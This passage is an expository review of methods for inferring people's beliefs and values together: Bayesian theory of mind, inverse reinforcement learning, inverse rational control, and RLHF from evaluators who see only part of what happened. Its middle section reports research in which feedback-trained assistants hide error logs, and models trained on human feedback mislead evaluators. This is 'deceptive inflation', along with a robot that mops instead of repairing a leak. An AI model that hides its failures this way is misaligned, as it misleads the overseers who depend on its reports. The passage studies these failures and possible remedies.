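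*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) tested how well the algorithm matches people's judgements. Participants watched a player move through a maze to collect one of four gems. Some gems were behind locked doors that opened only with a key of the same colour, and some keys were in closed boxes. Only the player knew what was in the boxes.

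In one maze, the player picks up a red key, which only the circular gem requires, so that gem must be the goal. The player also needs a blue key to reach it but walks past the first box, which suggests the blue key is elsewhere. The program reaches the same conclusions by listing every combination of a gem and an arrangement of keys, then reweighting the combinations after each move.

The researchers asked 100 people to judge what the player wanted and to rate statements such as "The player believes that there is a red key in box 1." Each person rated nine of the 18 mazes. The program's judgements correlated with theirs at 0.93 for goals and 0.92 for beliefs. A simpler program assumed that the player always moves physically closer to the gem, so it could not account for a detour to fetch a key. Its correlations were only 0.17 for goals and 0.04 for beliefs.

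These figures measure agreement with onlookers, who seemed to rate how strongly the player's moves supported each statement rather than its probability in the usual sense. A statement that there is a red key in box 1 *or* box 2 is true in more arrangements than one about box 1 alone, so it should start with a higher probability. The onlookers seemed to ignore this difference. When the program allowed for it, its correlation with their ratings of beliefs fell from 0.92 to 0.86.

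The two measures can differ widely, as the café example shows. Suppose the machine starts with a 10 per cent chance that the woman thinks A is closed. Her first walk raises that to only 17 per cent. But she would walk past 90 per cent of the time if she thought A was closed, compared with 50 per cent on average if she thought it was open. A measure of support that compares only these two figures gives 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or 64 per cent. A machine deciding whether to tell her that A is open needs the 17 per cent figure, so matching people's ratings is not quite the right target for it.

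Ying and colleagues made the problem much easier by giving the player complete and correct knowledge. Their program separates beliefs from values by assuming that every belief is true, so it has to infer only the goal and the true contents of the boxes. The researchers acknowledge that people can be uncertain or wrong. Their follow-up, *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2024), also covers statements about uncertainty and false belief. Its program's ratings again correlated highly with human ratings, while those of GPT-4o and Gemini Pro did not. Newer language models have since overtaken both.

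### Temptation or a false belief

The player in these mazes is also assumed to plan well. Evans and colleagues dropped that assumption when they modelled the roundabout walk to the vegetarian café. Their program allows for people who have false beliefs, give in to temptation, or both. Each possible person has a prior, a utility function, a noise level and a preference for the present of strength k, and may or may not foresee the effects of that preference.

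The program divides the utility of an outcome d steps away by 1 + kd. If k is 1 and each step is a day, $100 today is worth 100, while $110 tomorrow is worth only 55. But $100 in 30 days is worth 3.23, and $110 in 31 days is worth 3.44. Someone who discounts this way therefore plans to wait for the $110, but takes the $100 when the thirtieth day arrives. A naive person doesn't expect this change of mind, whereas a sophisticated one does and may take a longer route to avoid passing a doughnut shop.

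In one example, a person sets off for a vegetarian café but ends up in a doughnut shop on the way, having ignored another branch of the shop that was closer to where she started. She may be naive and have given in when she smelled the doughnuts. She may also not have known that the nearer branch was open, or she may like the second branch more.

The researchers asked 31 people to explain this walk and 40 to explain the roundabout one, without saying what the walker knew. In both cases, the program and the participants had the same three leading explanations, and both ranked false beliefs and ordinary preferences above temptation. The program ranked temptation lower because it explains the first walk only if the café is worth more than the doughnuts but not so much more that she would have resisted them. A false belief fits a wider range of utilities, so the program assigns it a higher probability.

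The observers' explanations depended heavily on what they knew about the walker. In another experiment, 120 people learned that she had accurate information and saw her go to the café twice beforehand. They then rated temptation as the best explanation of the first walk and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of the second. With false beliefs ruled out and her preference already fairly clear, they attributed the odd route to her planning.

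In a third experiment, the walker went to the doughnut shop twice and took the roundabout route to the café once. The program gave a 59 per cent chance that she preferred the café, while a version that did not model temptation inferred that she preferred doughnuts. Of 50 people, 54 per cent thought she preferred the café, but the reported margin of error was seven points, so the result is compatible with an even split.

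The program separates beliefs from values by assuming that people make only a few kinds of mistake. In the noodle shop example, the walker may be wrong about whether a shop is open, may discount the future in one particular way, and may act at random some of the time. For each mistake, the program initially treats all settings within fixed limits as equally likely. It leaves out other mistakes, such as reliably doing the opposite of what one wants, and would have to attribute behaviour caused by them to the ones it includes. Evans and colleagues called for tests on more realistic problems and for a standard other than agreement with human judges.

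### Learning beliefs from tasks with known goals

People also have beliefs about what their actions will do, which researchers call beliefs about dynamics. A driver who skids on ice may want to arrive safely but expect the car to stop sooner than it does. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, set out to estimate three things from one record of behaviour: the person's reward function, her beliefs about the dynamics, and the true dynamics. Their program adjusts all three to make the record as probable as possible. At each step, this probability is

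P(her action, given her rewards and beliefs) × P(what happens next, given the true dynamics).

Only the first factor contains her rewards and beliefs, so they can still compensate for each other.

Herman and colleagues tested the method by simulating a traveller on grids made from satellite images. The traveller moved in the intended direction 80 per cent of the time on open ground but 30 per cent of the time in forest. The program used the traveller's routes to estimate both the rewards and the chances of moving successfully. It needed far fewer routes than methods that estimated those chances separately, and did better when the researchers applied its estimates to a new map. It could also learn something about places where the traveller never went, because avoiding a short cut is evidence that the short cut is difficult.

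That evidence is sound only if the traveller knows the terrain. The general method has separate terms for beliefs and reality, but the experiment set them equal, which assumes that the traveller's beliefs are exactly correct. The experiment therefore shows how accurate beliefs can help a machine learn about the world, but not how a machine could detect inaccurate ones.

*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) describes a way to infer what a person wants when she has false beliefs about how her actions work. The machine first watches her perform tasks whose goals it knows, and infers her beliefs from what she does. It then uses those beliefs to infer what she wants in other tasks.

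Suppose someone moving a marker on a screen presses "up". She may want it to go up, or she may want it to go left and have confused the buttons. If the machine has asked her to move the marker left, it can infer that she has confused them. But one task is not enough to identify her beliefs, because someone who has only had to reach one target might believe that every button leads there. Giving her several targets narrows the possibilities, since a single set of beliefs has to explain all her choices.

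The method is mathematically close to inverse reinforcement learning, except that it takes a person's rewards as known and infers her beliefs about the effects of her actions. It assumes that she is Boltzmann-rational and plans with a softened version of the Bellman equation, in which these beliefs replace the true probabilities. It then searches for the single set of beliefs, shared across all tasks, that makes her observed actions most probable.

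In one simulation, a user believed that pressing a key directly set a marker's speed, but the keys controlled its acceleration, so the user kept overshooting the target. After 1,000 attempts at each of 49 targets, the program correctly inferred the false belief. In another simulation, on a small grid, the researchers scrambled the user's controls. Standard inverse reinforcement learning failed to learn the user's rewards, but the two-step method learned them accurately. A version of Herman and colleagues' method that inferred rewards and beliefs at the same time did better than chance but much worse than the two-step method. Reddy and colleagues note that their own method can in principle work without known rewards, but that finding the right beliefs then usually becomes too difficult.

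They also tested it on 12 people playing *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. The players often crashed, apparently because they underestimated gravity. The program tested which settings of the game's physics best explained their actions, and the best fit was a slower game. To help them, it then worked out where they expected each action to take the craft and chose an action that would actually take it there.

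With this help, players succeeded in landing significantly more often and crashed significantly less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game had carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25. But the craft also moved 30 per cent more slowly on average, which would probably have helped even players who understood gravity perfectly and merely reacted too slowly. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge a related possibility, that people may know the true dynamics but plan with a simpler model because the full calculation is too hard. The results show that it was useful to describe the players as having a false belief, but not that they had one.

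This method can separate beliefs from values because it assumes that the person's goal in the first set of tasks is known. The study of tennis players made the same assumption, which also suits education. Reddy and colleagues cite work by Rafferty and others that infers students' misconceptions from their moves in educational games and uses them to choose hints. However, the first tasks have to involve the beliefs that matter later. The largest dynamics models that Reddy and colleagues used in continuous tasks also had only seven adjustable parameters.

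### Assuming the structure of the problem

Sometimes no task has a known goal, but the machine knows the general form of the problem a person is solving. Suppose a man keeps a crab pot that holds one crab, and rows out every ten hours to empty it. He may think that crabs are plentiful and find rowing tiring, or think that they are scarcer and find it easy. If he wants the highest average return, he will choose the interval T that maximises

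(1 − exp(−T/m) − c) / T.

Here m is the average time he expects a crab to take to enter an empty pot, and c is the cost of a trip, measured in crabs. An interval of ten hours is best if m is 10 hours and c is 0.26, but also if m is 20 hours and c is 0.09.

Now suppose he keeps a second pot twice as far out, which doubles the cost of each trip. In the first case, his best interval for that pot is 17.7 hours, and in the second it is 15.4. The machine can now infer both his belief and his costs, but only by assuming that he expects crabs to be equally common in both places and that he chooses the best interval for each. If he thinks crabs are scarcer further out, it will get both answers wrong.

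Inverse rational control applies this idea to more complicated problems. Wu, Schrater and Pitkow introduced it in *Inverse Rational Control* (2018). The method assumes that the observer knows the structure of the problem, and that the person acts optimally given their own assumptions about it, which may be wrong. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) defines the task formally. The observer records the states of the world and the person's actions, then looks for the most probable parameters of a POMDP that the person might be solving, including the rewards and how the person thinks the world works. The method also estimates the person's beliefs at each moment, which the observer never sees.

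Kwon, Daptardar and colleagues developed the continuous version further in a 2020 paper with the same title. Their program first learns the best behaviour for a range of possible settings. When it then observes someone, it only has to find the settings whose best behaviour matches that person's. The program recovered the settings of a simulated agent, but the researchers had designed that agent to fit the method's assumptions, so this was an easier test than a person would be. They left real behaviour for later work.

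The method separates beliefs from values by assuming that it models the person's problem in the right form and that the person solves that problem optimally. If the man with the crab pot also rows out because he enjoys the exercise, the formula can allow for this by treating each trip as less of a burden. If he instead rows out whenever his brother visits, no setting of m and c will describe him correctly, but the program will still report the best-fitting one.

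### Presuming that beliefs are roughly accurate

Another way to separate beliefs from values is to give higher starting probabilities to accurate beliefs. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, did this by looking for the rewards and beliefs that maximise the average, over all observed steps, of

log P(her action, given her rewards and beliefs) + λ × log P(what happened next, according to her beliefs).

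The first term is higher if the beliefs help explain what she did, and the second is higher if they predict what really happened. The number λ sets how accurate the machine expects her beliefs to be before it sees her act. If λ is close to zero, the machine can attribute almost any belief to her. If λ is very large, the machine must attribute beliefs to her that fit what really happened, as economists do when they assume rational expectations.

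Wei and colleagues compared three values of λ on a grid of 25 squares, where a simulated traveller went from one corner to the opposite one, its only goal. With λ at 0.001, the program gave the goal 21 per cent of the estimated reward weight and spread the rest over other squares. The goal's share rose to 43 per cent with λ at 0.5, and raising λ to 10 made little difference. At the lowest setting, the program also inferred that the traveller falsely believed the grid allowed diagonal short cuts towards the goal, so it substituted optimistic beliefs for a strong desire to get there.

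The presumption of accuracy was correct in this test, but it would mislead the machine if the person was mistaken. Suppose the machine in the café example starts with a 90 per cent chance that the woman knows A is open, instead of 50. After her first walk, it gives only a 17 per cent chance that she prefers A. When she later sees that A is open and goes in, the chance rises to 64 per cent, compared with 83 when the machine started at 50. The machine can still detect her mistake because it initially allowed some chance of one. If it had been certain that she knew A was open, the evidence from her two visits would have cancelled out, leaving an even chance that she prefers A.

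Wei and colleagues also tested their two algorithms on harder problems that involved controlling simulated bodies, such as a hopping leg. Using ten expert demonstrations, the algorithms had the best results in six of nine settings. Wei and colleagues attribute this to how the method handles situations that the data don't cover. In those situations, a high λ has no effect on the presumed dynamics, and the fitting process makes the dynamics predict poor outcomes for anything the expert didn't do. The resulting controller therefore stays close to familiar situations.

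This caution is useful for a robot, but it can mislead a machine that is trying to learn what someone believes. The machine could conclude that a walker thinks the forest is dangerous when she has never needed to go there. Wei and colleagues leave open how to choose suitable starting probabilities for people who are biased or perform badly, the case that matters most for learning mistaken priors.

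### Language models and longer lists of hypotheses

None of these methods can infer an explanation that nobody has included, however much data they have. The woman who walked past café A may have preferred it and known it was open, but arranged to meet a friend at B. If the machine gives this fifth explanation a starting probability of 10 per cent and divides the rest equally among the original four, then after her first walk it puts the chance that she prefers A at 44 per cent, compared with 36 per cent when the explanation is left out.

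Language models can help by translating explanations into a form the algorithm can use. In Ying and colleagues' maze experiment, a language model translated each English statement about the player's beliefs into logic after seeing a few examples. The Bayesian program then calculated how probable the statement was. The language model only translated, so a person could inspect its translation and the program's calculation separately.

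A language model can also suggest the explanations. Given a description of the street and the woman's route, it might propose that she was meeting a friend, had fallen out with the owner of A, or had read an old notice that A was closed. The machine would still have to give each explanation a starting probability and work out what that explanation predicts. If the language model supplies those numbers too, its assumptions about people will affect the result, as they did with the digital twins.

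Testing such systems is difficult because nobody can observe beliefs directly. *MMToM-QA* (2024) tests systems with questions about people looking for objects in containers. In one type, the question says what a person is looking for. She has passed a container and still hasn't found the object, but she doesn't go back to check that container, so the system should infer that she doesn't think the object is there. In another type, the question says what she believes, and the system has to infer what she wants from that belief and her actions. These questions test whether a system understands how beliefs and goals together explain an action. They are easier than the café example, where the machine knows neither the woman's belief nor her goal.

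Longer lists also take more computing, since the machine must work out how the person would behave under every explanation. Rawat and Rust describe how quickly the computation grows for problems with many continuous quantities. Six quantities with ten possible values each give a million states. With two actions, a single round of the simplest solution method takes about two trillion operations, and solving the problem once requires many rounds. The machine would have to repeat this for each combination of beliefs and values.

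Researchers reduce the computation needed in different ways. Kwon and colleagues do most of the computation before observing anyone, by training one program for all the settings they plan to consider. Reddy and colleagues use a neural network to approximate the value of each action and penalise it for violating the Bellman equation, which avoids solving the problem again for every possible belief. Wei and colleagues estimate values from samples of imagined behaviour, but found that training could be unstable, with performance switching between nearly optimal and mediocre. A machine using approximations like these may infer the wrong beliefs or values even if the true explanation is among the candidates it compares.

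## What goes wrong when the machine assumes the wrong beliefs

Inferring beliefs and values together takes a lot of computing, so one shortcut is to assume that people believe whatever the machine knows to be true. Suppose a woman gives up 2 units of utility to avoid a harm that she thinks has a 20 per cent chance of happening. The harm must lower her utility by at least 10 units, since 0.2 × 10 = 2. If the true risk is 1 per cent, a machine that assumes she knows this will infer that the harm would lower her utility by at least 200 units, since 0.01 × 200 = 2.

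While the risk stays the same, the mistake is hard to notice, because both explanations predict that she will give up the 2 units again. The mistake leads to bad decisions when the risk changes. Suppose she would really lose 10 units from the harm, and a second hazard threatens her with the same harm at a risk that everyone agrees is 10 per cent. Avoiding that hazard is worth 1 unit to her, but the machine would give up 20 on her behalf, twice what she would lose from the harm itself.

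The machine can also make the opposite error and underestimate how bad a harm would be for her. If she refuses to give up 2 units to avoid a risk she puts at 1 per cent, the harm could be as bad for her as losing 200 units. If the true risk is 20 per cent and the machine assumes she knows this, it will conclude that the harm is no worse for her than losing 10 units. It may then fail to protect her from something she dreads.

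The size of these errors depends on the ratio between the probability the machine assumes and the one she believes. Assuming 50 per cent when she believes 51 changes the inferred harm by only 2 per cent, but assuming 1 per cent when she believes 2 doubles it. An error of one percentage point therefore distorts inferences about rare disasters the most.

The machine can sometimes detect its mistake by comparing choices. Suppose two hazards could cause the same harm, each with a true risk of 1 per cent, but a person puts one risk at 20 per cent and the other at 5. She will give up at most 2 units to avoid the first and 0.5 to avoid the second. If the machine assumes she knows the true risks, it will calculate that the harm is as bad for her as losing 200 units in one case and 50 in the other, so at least one of its assumptions must be wrong. But if she overestimates every risk by the same factor,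 all the calculations will give the same wrong answer.

### How much error an inference can tolerate

Every method of inverse reinforcement learning needs a behavioural model, an assumed link between a person's reward function and what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a machine cannot infer this model from her behaviour alone. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add that any realistic model will contain errors outside very narrow domains, because a complete one would have to answer many of the main questions of psychology and decision science. There will therefore always be some misspecification, a mismatch between the machine's model of how a person chooses and how she actually chooses.

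They therefore ask how wrong the behavioural model can be while the inferred reward function stays accurate. Misspecification may be manageable if a mostly accurate model is enough to infer a mostly accurate reward function, but it may be insurmountable in practice if a slight error in the model can cause a large error in the reward function.

Skalse and Abate analyse three standard behavioural models, in which a person always acts optimally, is Boltzmann-rational, or maximises causal entropy (pursues reward while keeping her choices as random as she can). For each model, they give necessary and sufficient conditions for the inferred reward function to remain sound when her real policy differs from the one the model predicts. These conditions apply to the model itself, so improving the algorithm without changing the model does not remove them.

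How accurate a reward function needs to be depends on its purpose. Skalse and Abate point out that a machine that only has to imitate someone can use a reward function that misstates her intentions, as long as it helps the machine copy her. The figure of 200 would be accurate enough to predict the woman's response to the first hazard, but it is useless for advising her about the second.

Wrong assumptions about patience cause similar errors. A machine that mistook the short-sighted walker for a patient one could estimate that her tea room was worth less than 5 to her when it was worth 10.

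Skalse and Abate found surprisingly little earlier research on which errors are tolerable, given that researchers have long known that the standard models are wrong. They cite Viano and colleagues (2021), who studied wrong assumptions about how the environment works and proposed a more robust algorithm, and Freedman and colleagues (2020), who found that wrong assumptions about which options a person was choosing from could have catastrophic results. A machine can get the options wrong because it is wrong about what the person believes. For example, if someone drives to work because she thinks the trains are on strike, her choice doesn't show that she prefers driving.

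### Feedback from someone who saw only part of what happened

The same problem arises when people judge a machine's behaviour instead of acting themselves. Developers train most chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare two pieces of behaviour and say which is better. The program infers a reward function from these comparisons and learns to score well on it. Someone rating a chatbot's answer has usually not seen the web pages that the chatbot read before writing it, but the standard analysis assumes that evaluators saw everything that happened.

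Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model an evaluator who sees only part of what happened and fills in the rest from her beliefs. Each possible history of events has a return, which is the total of its rewards. The evaluator sees an observation o, gives a probability to every history that might lie behind it, and averages their returns to get V(o). She then prefers o to another observation o′ with probability

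1 / (1 + exp(−β(V(o) − V(o′)))).

This is the Boltzmann formula for two options, with β as her reliability. It differs from the standard method only in assuming that she compares what she believes happened rather than what did happen.

Lang and colleagues' main example is an assistant that installs software. It has installed a set of graphics drivers and can now stop, or try to install CUDA, a toolkit that needs them. The evaluator sees only a log. With one of the settings they tested, the drivers alone are worth 1 and the drivers with CUDA are worth 11. A failed attempt brings the total to −4, or −5 if the assistant also suppresses the error messages. Half of all attempts succeed. When the log records only the drivers, the evaluator thinks it equally likely that the assistant stopped there or hid a failure. She therefore rates such a log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2.

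| What the assistant does | Average true return | Average return as the evaluator judges it |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and leaves errors visible | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 |

Training on the evaluator's judgements produces an assistant that hides its errors, even though she would think less of it if she knew. She is already fairly suspicious, but the assistant would still gain by hiding errors unless she put the chance of a hidden failure above five in six whenever she saw a log that showed no errors.

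Too much suspicion causes a different problem. Suppose that only one attempt in ten succeeds and that she puts the chance of a hidden failure at 90 per cent. The assistant should stop after installing the drivers, which is worth 1, but this leaves a quiet log, which she rates at −4.4. She correctly rates an open attempt to install CUDA at its average return of −2.5. Training therefore produces an assistant that attempts an installation that will probably fail, because she rates a visible failure above a quiet log.

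Lang and colleagues identify two failures. In deceptive inflation, the machine looks better than the best policy would because the evaluator overestimates it more. In overjustification, the machine earns less true return than the best policy would, and the evaluator underestimates it less. They prove that if each state of the world always produces the same observation, any policy that is best in the evaluator's judgement but not in fact must show at least one of these failures. Deceptive inflation is defined only by its effect on the evaluator, so a program with no intention to deceive can still show it.

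The evaluator's false belief about the assistant does more harm here than the missing error messages. If she knew that it always tried CUDA and always hid its failures, she would rate a quiet log at −5, and her ratings would average 3, the true figure. Lang and colleagues prove that the average rating is always correct when the evaluator knows the machine's policy and reasons perfectly. No real evaluator comes close to that. Wen and colleagues (2024) found the predicted failure in experiments with people, where language models trained on human feedback misled evaluators who lacked the time or skill to check the models' work.

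The evaluator also cannot always fix the problem by changing her answers. Lang and colleagues give an abstract example with three actions, which can be illustrated by a household robot that finds a leaking pipe. The robot can put a bucket under the leak, repair the pipe, or mop the floor and leave the pipe leaking. The repair is worth 10 to the owner, who is also the evaluator, the bucket 6 and mopping 0. If the repair fails, as it occasionally does, the robot puts out the bucket. The owner sees only a dry floor or a bucket. If she rewards dry floors, the robot will mop, because mopping always leaves the floor dry and repairing does not. If she rewards buckets, it will put out the bucket without trying the repair. No pattern of answers will lead an ordinary RLHF system to repair the pipe.

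### What the machine can recover if it knows her beliefs

A machine might do better with an accurate model of the evaluator's beliefs. Lang and colleagues represent these beliefs as a belief matrix, with a row for each observation and a column for each history. If the robot's repairs always work and the owner thinks a dry floor is equally likely to mean mopping or a repair, her matrix is as follows.

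| | Mopped only | Repaired the pipe | Put out a bucket |
|---|---|---|---|
| She sees a dry floor | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| She sees a bucket | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Multiplying each row by the values of the three actions gives her ratings, which are 5 for a dry floor (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10) and 6 for a bucket. The machine has to work backwards from the ratings to the values. From enough comparisons, it can learn that she rates a bucket 1 higher than a dry floor. It can then infer that the average value of mopping and repairing is 1 less than the value of the bucket, but not the individual values of mopping and repairing. Values of 20 for mopping, −10 for repairing and 6 for the bucket would produce the same comparisons. The worst action can therefore look like the best, even if the machine has a perfect model of the owner's beliefs and unlimited data. Lang and colleagues show that this can happen whatever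 the true values are.

They also prove exactly when it cannot happen. The comparisons determine every return, apart from a constant added to all of them, if and only if

ker B ∩ im Γ = {0}.

B is the belief matrix, and its kernel, ker B, contains every change to the returns that leaves all the evaluator's ratings the same. Adding 20 to mopping and subtracting 20 from repairing is one such change. Γ turns rewards for single states into returns for whole histories, so its image, im Γ, contains every set of returns that some reward function could produce. The condition therefore means that any change to the reward function that alters the returns also alters the ratings.

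The inference can still work when two histories look the same, if the second part of the condition holds. In another of their examples, an assistant installs the programming language Python and may then install NumPy, a library for it. A quiet log may mean that NumPy installed silently or that the assistant stopped. The evaluator's ratings of other, unambiguous logs determine the value of stopping, because the histories behind those logs share some of its states. If she rates the quiet log 2.5 above that value, and the machine knows she considers the two explanations equally likely, then a silent success must be worth 5 more than stopping.

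In the CUDA example, however, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors, so the evaluator's ratings determine only the average value of the two cases. A reward function that heavily favours success with errors hidden would fit her ratings equally well.

Lang and colleagues tested both examples with a simulated evaluator. They compared standard RLHF with a version given her belief matrix, in four settings where standard RLHF learned a suboptimal policy. The version given her beliefs learned the best policy in three of the four, though the researchers attribute one of these successes to luck, because the feedback in that case was also compatible with worse policies. In the fourth setting, which has the CUDA numbers in the table above, it still learned to hide errors. The test is a proof of concept with a handful of possible histories,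 and the program received the evaluator's exact beliefs, which nobody could supply for a real person.

An approximate belief matrix may be good enough. Lang and colleagues prove that if the true matrix leaves no ambiguity, a small enough error in the machine's version causes an error in the inferred returns that is at most proportional to it. But the constant of proportionality can be large when the evaluator's beliefs barely distinguish the possibilities. Suppose good work is worth 100 more than bad work, and an evaluator thinks that the work behind a detailed report is good 90 per cent of the time, and the work behind a brief one 10 per cent of the time. Her ratings of the two reports differ by 80. A machine that assumes her second figure is 15 per cent will divide 80 by 0.75 and infer that good work is worth 107 more than bad work. If her figures are instead 90 and 80 per cent, her ratings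 differ by 10. A machine that makes the same five-point error, taking the second figure to be 85 per cent, will divide 10 by 0.05 and infer a difference of 200.

### Beliefs about features

Because nobody forms a probability for every possible history of a computer's activity, Lang and Forré model an evaluator's beliefs about features instead, such as whether a piece of code is valid or contains a security flaw. The evaluator believes each feature is present to some degree in what she sees, and she likes or dislikes each feature to some degree. Her rating is the sum of these likes and dislikes, each weighted by how strongly she believes the feature is present.

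In one example, an evaluator rates four blocks of code, and four features matter: security flaws, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One block is valid but has a security flaw, which she misses. Because she never believes she is looking at a security flaw, her ratings contain no information about how much she dislikes security flaws. A machine could conclude that she *likes* them without contradicting any of her ratings.

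Lang and Forré then add a fifth block, which is also valid but has a flaw that the evaluator notices. Suppose she values valid code at 5 and a flaw at −20. She rates the new block at −15 and the one with the unnoticed flaw at 5. A machine that correctly models what she noticed can subtract 5 from −15 and get the correct value of −20 for a flaw. A machine that assumes she noticed both flaws has two ratings, 5 and −15, for what it treats as the same combination of features. If it looks for the closest fit, it will predict their average, −5, and value a flaw at only −10. The evaluator misses the same flaw in both cases, so the different results come from what the machine assumes she noticed.

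In general, the machine can recover her values if adding and subtracting her beliefs about the things she rates can produce every combination of features that can really occur. It can need fewer ratings if it starts with some information about her values. With four features, it normally needs four suitable ratings, but three can be enough if that information is, for instance, that anyone who likes one feature dislikes another just as much.

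A machine will rarely know the evaluator's own list of features. Lang and Forré prove that it can use a substitute that *covers* her true belief model, meaning that the substitute can represent every pairing of values and ratings that the true model allows. If the substitute also leaves no ambiguity, any values in it that reproduce her ratings will give the correct returns. But a covering model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one, and making it broader usually adds more.

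They suggest finding such a model by using the internal activity of a large AI model as the list of features, since researchers have found that many human concepts correspond to simple directions in it. The difficulty is representing what the evaluator believes. If she is mistaken only because she can't see some of the information, the AI model can be given the same limited view. But when she misunderstands what she does see, the AI model has to reproduce her misunderstanding. Lang and Forré suggest prompting it to think like a typical human evaluator, or training it further to do so. They regard this as the most speculative part of the proposal, because a model may imitate a person's answers while its internal activity still represents the facts correctly. They offer the idea as a starting point for experiments and report none of their own.

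If the internal activity consists of 4,000 numbers that can all vary independently, the machine also needs at least 4,000 suitable ratings, unless it can rule out many possible values beforehand.

### When the machine has seen less than the person

In all these examples, the machine has more information than the person. The reverse is common in medicine, where a doctor at the bedside sees things that never reach the patient's records. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital that uses treatment A for patients with low blood pressure, who make up a quarter of the total, and treatment B for the rest. If the records omit blood pressure, a standard method may infer that B is the better treatment and that the doctors choose the wrong treatment a quarter of the time.

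Benac and colleagues ask how small a change to the recorded observations would make the experts' actions look optimal. They don't try to reconstruct the missing facts. Their method works in two stages:

1. It fits a single reward function to all the recorded cases, as standard inverse reinforcement learning does, and then freezes it.
2. It gives each case its own adjustments to the reward for particular actions in particular situations. It penalises the total size of the adjustments, so that it makes only those it needs to explain what the expert did.

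The method uses the average size of the adjustments to measure how much information may be missing. It counts an adjustment once per case, even if it helps explain several decisions, because one missing fact can help explain several too.

The experiments tested the method on three simulated navigation tasks, a simulator of cancer treatment, and real intensive-care records from the MIMIC-IV database. These records cover the treatment of low blood pressure with drugs, fluids, both or neither. The accuracy figures below for the navigation tasks cover only the places where a hidden fact determined which way the traveller went.

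| Setting | Accuracy of standard method | Accuracy with adjustments | Average size of adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one hidden fact, one decision | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation, one hidden fact, two decisions | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation, two hidden facts, two decisions | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Cancer, one weak predictor hidden | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Cancer, everything hidden except time | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
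| Intensive care, all recorded measurements | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care, time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care, time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

Gains in accuracy alone are weak evidence, since large enough adjustments could explain any series of decisions. The size of the adjustments is better evidence. It roughly doubles when a second hidden fact is added, but stays about the same when one fact governs two decisions. In intensive care, adding measurements with little bearing on treatment hardly changes the size, while adding all the recorded measurements more than halves it. The method can also locate the gaps. In the cancer simulator with only time recorded, the largest adjustments fell around months 3, 9 and 22, when the standard method's predictions were worst.

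Benac and colleagues get these results by assuming that the experts acted almost optimally on what they knew. If a doctor instead gave the wrong treatment because of a false belief about a drug, the method would attribute her mistake to information missing from the records. So the size of the adjustments can't show whether the doctors knew something that the records omit or believed something untrue. The method also freezes the shared reward function before making any adjustments, so it measures how far that function may mislead but doesn't correct it. It needs much more data when the records contain many variables. Its best use is probably to show researchers which decisions to ask the doctors about.

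### Choosing a remedy

A machine that is uncertain about someone's beliefs can keep every reward function that fits her feedback and act cautiously. Picking one arbitrarily is dangerous. Lang and colleagues construct a case in which some of the reward functions that fit the evaluator's feedback lead to worse behaviour than ignoring the limits of her view. But caution can also lead to a worse outcome. The robot with the leaking pipe knows that the bucket is worth 6, and that mopping and repairing average 5. Either of those two could be terrible, so the cautious choice is the bucket. The owner gets 6 when she could have had 10, and comparing more dry floors and buckets won't change that.

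If the machine considers a wider range of beliefs, it is less likely to exclude the one the person actually holds, but its conclusions are also less precise. If the woman in the first example would give up at most 2 units, and the machine allows that she may have put the risk anywhere from 1 to 20 per cent, the harm is as bad for her as losing between 10 and 200 units. If it allows for anything from 0.1 to 50 per cent, the range is 4 to 2,000.

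Asking her would help far more. Even a vague answer, such as "somewhere between 15 and 25 per cent", would narrow the range to between 8 and about 13. People's stated probabilities are often incoherent, and she may not remember what she thought at the time. But her answer would have to be very wrong to be worse than assuming she knew the true figure. The machine can't ask about everything, so it should save its questions for cases where the answer would change what it does.

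The robot needs to show the owner the pipe so that she can tell a repair from a mopped floor and rate the two differently. Asking about her beliefs would not help, because the robot's model of what she thinks when she sees a dry floor is already correct. Lang and colleagues suggest letting evaluators question the machine about what it did. This would have a similar effect if they could rely on its answers, but getting an AI system to report the information it has in terms that people understand is an unsolved problem. Lang and colleagues credit Mallen and Belrose (2024) with a cheaper option, which is to combine many quick judgements based on partial information with a few expensive ones from people who have seen everything.

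## Serving several people with different priors

A machine that serves several principals needs a rule for weighing their wishes against each other. Researchers who want an AI system to follow people's combined preferences usually justify this with a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes. Suppose that each person ranks gambles by expected utility, that the machine does so too, and that the machine prefers one gamble to another whenever everybody does. Harsanyi proved that the machine must then maximise a weighted sum of their utility functions. For two people, this is

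w₁U₁ + w₂U₂,

with weights that stay the same whatever happens. Because the scale of each utility function is arbitrary, someone has to fix it before the weights mean anything.

The theorem assumes that the machine and all the people agree on the probabilities, and it fails when people use their own. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) points out that this assumption is implicit.

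### When no single forecast will do

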